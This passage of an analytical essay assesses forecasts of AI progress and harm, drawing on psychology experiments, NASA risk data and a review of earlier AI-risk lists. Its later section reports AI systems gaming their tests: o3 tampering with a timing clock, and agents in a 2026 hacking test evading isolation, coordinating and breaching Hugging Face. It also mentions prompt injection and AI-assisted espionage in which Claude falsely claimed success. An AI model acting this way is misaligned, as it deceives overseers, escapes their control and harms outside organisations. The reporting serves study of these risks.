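Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated progress in AI itself, at least on test scores. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt paid experienced forecasters to predict the best results that AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks, or standard tests. On competition mathematics problems, the best system then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent only in 2025, but the best score in June 2022 was already 50 per cent. On a test of general and professional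 knowledge, they expected 57 per cent and the best system scored 67.5. Their forecasts were closer on the two vision benchmarks, slightly too low for recognising actions in videos and slightly too high for recognising images altered to fool the system.

People who worried about AI also underestimated its progress. In early 2022 the safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but both had thought the result unlikely, and a single result is weak evidence that he is the better forecaster.

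The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasters in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had also underestimated it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat such underestimation as a danger in itself, because safety measures lag when capabilities appear sooner than experts expect.

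Some forecasts expected progress too soon. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI systems take over much of AI research within about two years. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, checked its predictions for 2025, it estimated that measurable progress had gone at very roughly two thirds of the predicted speed. The median expert predicted slower progress than occurred, and this prominent group of worried forecasters predicted faster progress, so the errors of either are not a reason to adopt the other's dates.

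When forecasts of a technology's capability are wrong, forecasts of its harm are not necessarily wrong in the same direction. Ehrlich was right about population growth but wrong about famine. The makers of CFCs could have forecast their sales perfectly without knowing that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Whether a capable AI system causes a catastrophe also depends on factors such as what the system tends to do, who uses it and how well people defend themselves.

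Ord's estimate combines a 50 per cent chance of people creating something more intelligent than humanity with a 20 per cent chance of then losing control, which gives a risk of 10 per cent. If fast progress raised the first figure to 90 per cent and the second stayed the same, the risk would rise to 18 per cent. To keep it at 10, the chance of losing control would have to fall to about 11 per cent, and benchmark scores don't show whether it has. Given those scores, anyone who put the risk low *because* dangerous systems were many decades away should now put it higher, while someone whose optimism rests on human defences has less reason to change.

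### Crying wolf

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, for fear that people would use it for disinformation and other abuse. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, although Meta had already released a model above that threshold. Many people conclude from such episodes that the next warning about AI will also be unfounded.

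The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that the prediction "this will happen eventually, and it might be now" has not failed just because the event didn't happen this time. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that an untested drug may be dangerous. The patient takes 100 milligrams and is fine. The doctor warns against 250 and then against 500, and the patient takes both and is fine. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

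The doctor does learn something from the safe doses. Suppose she was considering ten increasing doses and thought there was a 50 per cent chance that one of them would be the first lethal one, with each equally likely. The first dose then had a 5 per cent chance of killing the patient. After three safe doses, the chance that any of the ten is lethal has fallen from 50 to 41 per cent. But the chance that the next one is lethal has risen to almost 6 per cent, because the remaining probability is spread over seven doses instead of ten. The drug now looks safer overall, as the patient says, but the doctor is right to be at least as worried about the next dose as she was about the first.

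The result depends on her having good reason to expect a lethal dose somewhere in that range. She does, because any substance is poisonous in a large enough quantity. Sceptics dispute whether AI has such a threshold, and Alexander assumes in his story that it does. If the danger might lie at any level or at none, a long run of harmless systems can also lower the chance that the next one is dangerous.

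The confidence of the warnings also matters. A forecaster who gives each of three independent disasters a 5 per cent chance should expect to see none of them about 86 per cent of the time, so three quiet outcomes are only weak evidence against her forecasts. If she had given each a 50 per cent chance, she should expect that result only one time in eight. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models gave no date for a catastrophe, and a proposal for strict rules is not a prediction that disaster will follow without them. Past outcomes can't show whether warnings with neither a date nor a probability were reliable.

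Some forecasters' records do justify giving their warnings less weight. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, pointed out in 2022 that Yudkowsky had predicted in 1999, when he was about twenty, that powerful nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and would probably wipe out humanity. Garfinkel argued that people should therefore defer less to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. If someone would issue the same warning whatever the evidence, that warning is no evidence for or against the danger. Discounting it leaves the estimate that the other evidence supports, which may be high or low.

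After 1976, an American could reasonably have trusted the government's flu experts less. In 2009 a different swine flu virus did spread around the world, and American health authorities later estimated that it killed at least 150,000 people in its first year. Critics accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating that threat too, because the death toll was so far below that of 1918.

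## Experiments and engineering data on incomplete lists of dangers

Although nobody can rerun the forecasts of the 1930s with a longer list of dangers, psychologists can test on a small scale how an incomplete list affects people's judgments. They give two groups the same question, leave part of the list off one group's copy and compare the answers. Engineering also provides evidence, because engineers often calculate how dangerous a machine will be before anyone uses it. If people then use it hundreds of times, the accidents show how much the calculation left out.

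### A car that won't start

Engineers draw a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system might fail. The failure goes at the top and branches down into main causes, then into the specific faults behind each one. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete.

They asked college students to consider 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to divide the 100 among the causes on a fault tree. One group saw six named causes and a seventh branch called "all other problems". Two other groups saw shorter trees, each with three of the six named causes missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

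| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First short tree (29 people) | Second short tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5% | missing | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | missing | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1% | missing | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
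| Correct figure for "all other" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The first short tree left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students who kept these causes in mind would have put them under "all other problems", raising that branch from its 7.8 per cent share on the full tree to 46.8 per cent. It rose only to 14 per cent. The students assigned most of the missing failures to the battery and the fuel system, which the tree still listed.

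Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience made the same mistake. They put 6 per cent of failures under "all other" on the full tree and 21.5 per cent on the first short tree, where the correct figure was 44.1 per cent. Slovic and his co-authors call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing failures to "all other" and the students moved 16 per cent, though some of the difference may be chance because only 29 mechanics took part. The mechanics still failed to account for more than half of the missing failures.

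In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list therefore lowered their estimate of the total and raised the share they gave to each listed cause. If forecasters treat existential risks the same way, an incomplete list will lead them to underestimate the total risk and overestimate AI's share of it.

The experiment is limited as evidence about unforeseen dangers because the students were overlooking things they already knew, since most drivers have heard of an ignition system. People seem unlikely to allow more for causes that nobody knows, but the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't compare anyone's answers with repair records. The "correct" figures are only estimates from other people who saw the full tree, and those estimates depended on how the researchers had drawn it. When the researchers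 split one branch into two, people attributed about 30 per cent more failures to the same set of faults.

### Why people overlook what is missing

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo repeated the experiment with managers in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). The managers also put too little under "all other", but did better after trying to think of further causes themselves.

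That remedy suggests one explanation, which psychologists call availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page comes to mind less easily. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others, ambiguity about where a cause belongs and the credibility of the tree. If the tree omits the starting system, for instance, someone might reasonably file a bad cable between the battery and the starter under "battery". Readers may also assume that the tree's creator included all the main causes, in which case a small "all other" branch makes sense.

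Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the fault tree's source seemed, and separately observed people thinking of causes and sorting them into categories. They found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity worsened the problem when a tree's designers couldn't remove it. People had clear ideas of what a credible fault tree looks like, but their trust in the tree caused none of the shortfall.

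A forecaster can apply the managers' remedy to AI by trying to name more dangers before estimating anything. This should help with underappreciated dangers, which the forecaster may recall because someone has already described them. It would have done little to help a chemist in 1935 identify the dangers of CFCs, which no one had yet described.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such mistakes in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same deaths, but people tend to judge the second more likely.

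Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the theory's main formula:

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

P(A, B) is the probability a person gives to A rather than B when exactly one of them must be true. The "support" for A, written s(A), is how strong the evidence for A seems to that person. Under one rule, support generally grows, or at least doesn't shrink, when someone breaks a description into named parts, and it grows further if the person judges each part separately and adds up the results.

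In an invented example, "AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 8, so the probability of catastrophe is 2/10, or 20 per cent. An author then describes three routes to catastrophe in detail, and its support rises to 3. The probability becomes 3/11, or 27 per cent, although the reader has learned no new facts. If a different author instead described several ways in which people keep AI systems under control, and this raised the support for "no AI catastrophe" from 8 to 12 while the other stayed at 2, the probability would fall to 2/14, or 14 per cent.

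Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 115 students and staff at Stanford. They told each participant that an imaginary student had taken a certain course, such as statistics, and was definitely majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The participant then gave the probability of each major, with the questions in mixed order. The four answers should have added up to 100 per cent, but 108 of the 115 participants gave totals above that.

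According to the theory, the probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent because a person judging economics merges the other three majors into "not economics" and gives the evidence for them less weight than if the question named them. If all four majors had equal support but the unnamed ones counted for only half, each major would get 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent, and the total would be 160 per cent. Koehler and colleagues mention that other researchers found totals above 100 per cent among physicians and options traders judging matters in their own fields.

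The totals were higher still for statistics and Western civilisation courses than for physics and French literature. A separate group had rated the first two courses as closely related to all four majors. Such a course made each major seem more likely when people considered that major by itself, even though a course that fits every major equally well should not change the total.

Forecasters could make a similar mistake when they hear of rapid technological progress and then rate one catastrophe after another. Anyone can see the mistake about the four majors by adding up the answers, but the total for catastrophes may rightly rise because survival becomes less likely, so addition won't show whether it has risen too far.

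### Too low for the unlisted, perhaps too high for the familiar

These experiments give two reasons to distrust a table like Ord's. Forecasters will tend to assign too little probability to dangers listed only as "unforeseen" or "other", and they may assign too much to a danger that many people have described in detailed scenarios. AI is an obvious candidate for the second error. If a forecaster estimated the probability of each of Aird's five routes to an AI catastrophe separately, the answers would probably add up to more than a single estimate for AI as a whole.

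The higher figure isn't necessarily wrong. Koehler and colleagues suggest that naming the parts of an event may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or may make those possibilities more prominent. A reminder would improve the estimate, while added prominence would inflate it. The AI entry may also omit routes that nobody has described, which would tend to make it too low. Support theory therefore justifies some suspicion of AI's share of the total, but it can't show whether 1 in 10 is too high.

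Carpenter and colleagues propose separating the people who write AI scenarios from the underwriters who price them, but this would not remove this effect. Underwriters may not share an author's attachment to a story, but they would still consider each named scenario individually and all other possibilities only vaguely.

*Facts vs. Fears* describes how the same effect can defeat attempts to reassure people. An engineer who wants to show that burying nuclear waste in salt is safe might list every way radioactivity could escape and explain why each is improbable. The audience may go home thinking that they hadn't realised so much could go wrong. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when early researchers in genetic engineering drew attention to some remote risks and the scariest scenarios then got the most publicity.

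The specialists in these disputes could also be wrong. When people give a range that they are 98 per cent sure contains an unknown quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2 per cent of the time. In the experiments that Slovic and colleagues review, it fell outside 20 to 50 per cent of the time. In another test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it. Slovic and colleagues concluded that vivid images could exaggerate the public's fear of nuclear power while experts overlooked ways a reactor might fail, so psychology alone couldn't settle who was right.

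### Comparing calculated risk with accidents

Accident records offer a better check. The NASA-funded study *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, used them to estimate how much danger engineers' calculations leave out.

These calculations are probabilistic risk assessments. Analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each, often with fault trees, and combine them into a total. The method works well for a pump that fails and starves an engine of fuel, but less well for parts that affect each other in ways nobody designed. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, for example, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Analysts who assumed that the five systems would fail independently would have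 judged this almost impossible.

The study's main measure is a ratio:

K = actual risk from all causes / risk from known causes

"Known" here means the analysts included the cause and rated it about right. A ratio of 1 means they missed nothing important, and a ratio of 5 means they missed four fifths of the risk.

| System | K when new | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz/Molniya rockets | about 10 | Developed under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War |
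| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | about 5 | Mature technology in a new combination |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 | Developed under moderately strong time pressure |
| Delta rocket | about 1 | Built on the earlier Thor rocket |
| Nuclear reactors, core melts | 4 to 10 | Compared with a prediction from 1975 |

The Shuttle's ratio comes from two runs of a computer model. After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, NASA analysts built a risk model that included everything they had learned from that accident and from the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. They used it to estimate the risk of each earlier flight, which was about 1 in 12 for the first. Benjamin and colleagues then lowered the probabilities of the two causes behind the accidents to estimate the risk a careful assessment would have found without that knowledge. The full risk was about five times this known risk before the 25th flight, on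 which *Challenger* broke up, and about three times before the 87th.

Real estimates from the period were further apart. In 1982 a consulting firm relied on engineering judgement and put the risk of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another firm made more use of data on past failures and estimated about 1 in 35. Neither firm had foreseen the accidents, but the second estimate was much closer to 1 in 12.

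At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the Shuttle still had about a 12 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without losing a crew, as it did. Those successes made it look far safer than it was.

### How rockets became safer

Between 1957 and 1999, new launchers failed on 28 per cent of their first five flights (21 of 75), compared with about 7 per cent of all their flights. Atlas had its first ten failures within 19 launches.

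Nobody had made a probabilistic risk assessment of the early rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from how failures declined. They admit that the initial failure rates depend on the method, and that other researchers got both higher and lower figures from the same data. The difference between Atlas and Delta is easier to trust because it has a simple explanation. Thor, Delta's predecessor, failed on five of its ten launches in its first year. Most of the hidden faults had already shown up in Thor, and Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

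On the study's fitted curves, each vehicle's total risk halved after roughly 40 flights. The rate was similar for all vehicles because every programme investigated each failure and changed the vehicle's design or operation. Learning this way was expensive, since Atlas would have failed about 12 times in its first 40 flights if it had followed its curve exactly.

A repair could also introduce a new danger. By the late 1990s NASA had stopped using Freon, a trade name for CFCs, to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank. The change unexpectedly caused more debris to hit the vehicle and raised the total risk by about 80 per cent.

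### Reactors and the prediction of 1975

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1978 a review committee was certain that the study's error ranges were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. The core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted the following year.

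By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate of one per 20,000. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000, or 10 times the predicted rate.

Three accidents is a small sample. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more by 2012 would have been about 4 per cent, so bad luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The comparison is also loose, because the prediction was for American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. On the other hand, Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because it had one initial cause. Counting its three core melts separately, which they say one could technically do, would raise the overall ratio from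 4 to between 6 and 7.

### The margins that NASA's analysts recommend

Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk of any new system. The margin is K minus 1, so a margin of 4 means adding four times the known risk. They list these values:

| Type of system | Margin, as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and risk has levelled off | 0 |
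| Proven technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | about 1 |
| New technology under moderate time pressure, or under significant pressure with safety still first | about 2 |
| New technology under significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 |
| New technology under extreme time pressure, with safety well behind and a very hierarchical management | up to 9 |

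If a space agency accepts at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew on a new vehicle and applies a margin of 4, its engineers would have to get the calculated risk down to 1 in 500.

The table is a rough guide, as Benjamin and colleagues say. They cite Delta as the reason for a margin of about 1, which implies a ratio of 2, but elsewhere they put Delta's ratio at about 1. Most rows also rest on one or two programmes that differed in several ways. Soviet engineers were more rushed than Delta's designers, but they also had no Thor to learn from, so it is hard to tell how much of their higher ratio came from haste.

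### Underappreciated, not unknown

Benjamin and colleagues call the causes of both Shuttle losses underappreciated, so a ratio of 5 does not mean that four fifths of the Shuttle's danger came from things nobody had imagined. On *Challenger*, hot gas leaked past a rubber seal called an O-ring in a booster rocket and ruptured the fuel tank. On *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam punctured the edge of a wing during launch, and hot gas entered the hole during the return to Earth. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle, but they rated these dangers too low, partly because earlier flights had gone well and partly because nobody had properly checked the methods for predicting the damage.

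Benjamin and colleagues think years of testing had removed most of the truly unknown faults before the first flight. The reactor accidents also had causes that people could have described. The control room at Three Mile Island lacked adequate instruments, and the operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions of a kind that risk analysts didn't include in their models. The study counts Fukushima as a known risk, though some people would call it underappreciated.

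This affects which entries in Ord's table a reader should change. Raising the catch-all would be the obvious correction if calculations had missed mostly unforeseen dangers. But if they missed dangers someone had already identified, as with the O-rings, the rows to correct are the named ones, including AI. The Shuttle is therefore better evidence for taking engineers' existing warnings seriously than for shifting attention from AI to the unknown.

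### Applying the ratios to AI

A ratio that works for small probabilities can give absurd answers for large ones. For example, someone might place AI in the last row of the margin table, since it is a new technology that companies are racing to develop. Multiplying Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 by that row's ratio of 10 would then make catastrophe certain. Using the ratio for AI also has more fundamental problems.

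The ratio applies only to a known risk that analysts have estimated in a full assessment, in line with experience of similar systems. Ord's figure is a judgement about AI as a whole and may already include some allowance for routes he hadn't thought of, so multiplying it could count the same uncertainty twice. In his table, the sum of all the rows is about 1.2 times the sum of the rows other than "unforeseen". That implied ratio is well below 5, but NASA's ratio also includes dangers that engineers had named but underrated, which Ord's doesn't.

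Engineers could measure the ratios only because rockets failed often and they survived to study the wreckage. Atlas's designers learned a great deal from a dozen failures, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody in a position to make a second attempt safer. A period without one would be weak evidence of safety, as the Shuttle's 24 flights before the Challenger disaster show. AI systems also change more between versions than a rocket does between launches. New systems may keep fixes made to old ones, as Delta did with Thor's, but they may also fail in ways that only a more capable system can.

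Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose a way to handle unknown causes without a fixed ratio. They start with a belief about the total risk that comes from experience of similar systems, compare it with the risk from known causes, and attribute the difference to unknown ones. If known and unknown causes are independent, the formula is:

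unknown risk = (total risk − known risk) / (1 − known risk)

If the total risk is 30 per cent and the known risk is 10 per cent, the unknown risk is about 22 per cent. For rockets, the starting belief is easy to defend because failure rates have historically not fallen below around 1 in 200 launches. An engineer who calculates 1 in 5,000 for a new design has therefore probably missed something.

Everett and Dezfuli don't think the need for a starting belief is much of an obstacle, because someone without one would have no grounds for suspecting unknown causes at all. That seems too strong, since a critic of Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age could have suspected a gap in nineteenth-century physics without knowing how large it was. For AI, the starting belief would have to come from similar systems, and people disagree about which systems, if any, are similar.

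The engineering data are more useful for judging a developer's claim that a particular AI system is safe. Such a claim may resemble a risk assessment, with a list of ways the system could cause serious harm and an argument that each is unlikely. The history of rockets and reactors is a good reason to assume the total risk is higher than the developer estimates, even if nobody can say whether to multiply the estimate by 2 or 10.

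Unlike existential AI failures, lesser ones recur, and people can repair the system afterward. How much people learn from them about larger dangers depends on the repairs. After *Columbia*, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal holes made by tiny meteoroids. A patch that only stopped one shape of foam from breaking off would have protected against much less.

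## Deployed AI systems: which harms were predicted

Rocket engineers could compare their calculated risks with the accidents that followed. AI has a shorter history, but researchers began publishing detailed lists of its possible harms about ten years ago, and enough has happened since to check some of them as forecasts.

Three papers published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 described different kinds of harm from AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five kinds of accident that a badly designed system might cause, using the example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or shut off its camera so that it sees no mess. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described attacks that people could carry out with AI that already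 existed or seemed plausible within five years. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks from systems that generate text.

### What should count as a hit

Brundage and colleagues predicted that malicious uses of AI would increase as society used more of it. Nobody should get much credit for that, since the same is true of electricity and computer networks, as they pointed out themselves. A fair rule would count a prediction as a hit only if:

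- the list said who or what would cause the harm, and roughly how, so that a reader can think of an event that would not fit;
- the harm had still to happen when the list appeared;
- it then happened to real people or organisations, and not only in an experiment.

An event after the list's time limit counts as late. A list should also not be penalized for dangers it explicitly excludes. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, excluded superintelligence and systems that handle images as well as text.

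The second condition removes about half of the 2021 list, because Weidinger and colleagues marked 11 of the 21 risks as already "observed", including the tendency of the language model GPT-3 to associate Muslims with terrorism. Some of the ten "anticipated" risks are too broad to score as forecasts. For example, "Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality" would fit wider wage gaps, duller work, and several other outcomes.

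### Systems that game their tests

Developers train many AI systems to raise a score that stands in for the intended task. In reward hacking, the system raises the score without doing the task. By 2016, game-playing programs had already exploited glitches to win, and an electronic circuit that was supposed to evolve into a timekeeper had instead become a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The forecast that year was that such cases would become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex. The forecast could have been wrong, for example if better training had eliminated reward hacking.

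In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, it tampered with the clock that timed the program. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. METR thought the rates might differ partly because the model could read the scoring rules in the first set.

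A year later, the same kind of behaviour harmed an outside company. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its AI agents had probably carried out the 11–13 July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

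The Hugging Face attack counts as a correct prediction for the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues, although the list covers only half of what happened. It deals mostly with accidents caused by a single system and leaves deliberate misuse to others. Brundage and colleagues wrote about computer attacks but assumed that a person would order them. Neither work describes hundreds of copies of a system jointly breaking into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

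The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and backed by about 30 governments, gave a partial warning when it came out in February. It noted that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. On the larger danger of AI systems escaping human control altogether, it judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in some of them.

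### Spies, swindlers and propagandists

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, but they expected hackers to increasingly automate their work, from choosing targets to avoiding detection. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though Claude's output had included false claims of success. The report is a company's account of the misuse of its own product, and outside security researchers complained that it gave them little to check.

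The campaign took place in September 2025, about two and a half years after the five-year period of the 2018 list had ended. In a survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 62 per cent of respondents at a hackers' conference had expected attackers to use AI much sooner, within 12 months. They may have been right without anyone noticing, because it is hard to tell from the damage whether a person or a program wrote a malicious email.

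Brundage and colleagues also thought that a chatbot might "eventually" pose as another person in a video chat. Something close to this happened in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call on which the other participants, including the firm's finance chief, were fakes.

Faked videos of politicians appeared when predicted but had less effect than people had feared. In March 2022 a video appeared to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and fooled few people. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined AI-made material that journalists had collected from elections in 2024. They found that half of it was not meant to deceive anyone, and that the deceptive items would have been cheap to make without AI. Such a collection can't show how many votes the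 fakes changed or how many fakes nobody noticed.

The forecast about political persuasion was right about the strength of AI persuasion but probably wrong about the mechanism. Brundage and colleagues expected propagandists to tailor each message to its reader. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested this on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that giving a model information about the reader made little difference. Models were more persuasive when developers had trained them to persuade and when they made more factual claims, many of which were false. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and, in an experiment with real donations, had nearly three times as much effect per conversation as professional canvassers. Both papers studied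 willing participants. The *International AI Safety Report* found that people do use AI for manipulation in ordinary life, but that the practice was not yet widespread.

The forecasts about physical attacks have been the least accurate. In one scenario from the 2018 list, a cleaning robot kills a finance minister, and others involve swarms of autonomous drones. Armies now use partly autonomous drones, most visibly in Ukraine, but no terrorist attack with an AI-guided swarm has been publicly confirmed. Researchers have fooled self-driving software with altered road signs in experiments, but no one is known to have deliberately crashed a car this way. Brundage and colleagues had noticed that robotics was advancing more slowly than the rest of AI, but still expected the means of attack to develop faster than defences in the near term.

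### The biology trial

Today the best-known fear about AI misuse is that it will help amateurs make biological weapons. None of the 2018 scenarios involves a pathogen, and Weidinger and colleagues discuss weapons only in connection with computer code. The warning became prominent later. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks.

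Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks relevant to work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The main outcome was completion of the core tasks, which about four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and about five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent) achieved.

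The trial had too few successes to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so AI might have hindered participants or helped them considerably.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn amateurs into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about present models, which are much more capable, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with them. It also provides little evidence about trained people. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with new kinds of biological or chemical weapons.

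### Chatbots and mental health

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. OpenAI denies responsibility. Other families have brought similar cases, and doctors and journalists have described people whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It had about 800 million weekly users, so this was roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. The figures don't measure how often the chatbot improved or worsened these people's condition.

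Weidinger and colleagues had described most of the elements in 2021. They warned that a truthful answer to a question about suicide could contribute to self-harm. They reported that when doctors testing a medical chatbot asked whether an invented patient should kill themselves, it replied "I think you should". They mentioned that false information could strengthen beliefs people already held, that users might turn to a chatbot for therapy, that companies might build addictive products, and that future systems might serve as companions.

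These remarks are scattered through three of the list's six risk areas: information hazards, misinformation, and harms from conversation with a computer. None of the 21 risks is emotional dependence on a chatbot or losing touch with reality because of one. Weidinger and colleagues give disappointment as their example of the psychological harm of treating a chatbot as human. A company that checked its product against only the 21 headings could have missed the problem, though it might have suspected it after reading the full text carefully.

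Other people had come closer. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. In 1976 he recalled his surprise that short conversations with it could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a medical journal whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, about two years before such reports became common. The danger was therefore foreseen but underappreciated. By 2026 it had its own place in the classifications. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which sorts 1,331 incidents involving children, has one category for self-harm and worsening mental health and another for manipulation and dependency.

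### Two more gaps in the lists

In late 2017, before Brundage and colleagues had finished their work, people began making sexual deepfakes by using AI to put other people's faces into pornographic videos. The 2018 list gives these videos one paragraph, as an early sign that viewers would no longer be able to trust video. It doesn't discuss the harm to the people whose faces were used, most of them women. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses sexual deepfakes as its example of a harm common enough to show up easily in surveys of the whole population. In January 2026 regulators in several countries began investigating xAI's chatbot Grok because users were getting it to undress women and children in photographs.

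The other gap is prompt injection, in which a language model reading a document can follow instructions in it as though its user had written them. Programmers noticed and named the problem in 2022. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. As with thalidomide, people had foreseen the general danger but not the specific one. Brundage and colleagues had warned that attackers would exploit the peculiar weaknesses of AI systems, and had named altered images and corrupted training data, but none of the three lists includes prompt injection.

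| Outcome | Harm | Where predicted | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted and observed | Systems game their tests, more often as they grow more complex | 2016 list | Cheating by o3 in 2025; Hugging Face attack in 2026 |
| Predicted and observed | Impersonation on a video call | 2018 list | Arup fraud, 2024 |
| Later than feared | Largely automated hacking | 2018 list | Espionage with Claude, 2025 |
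| Weaker than feared | Faked videos of politicians | 2018 list | Zelensky video, 2022; elections of 2024 |
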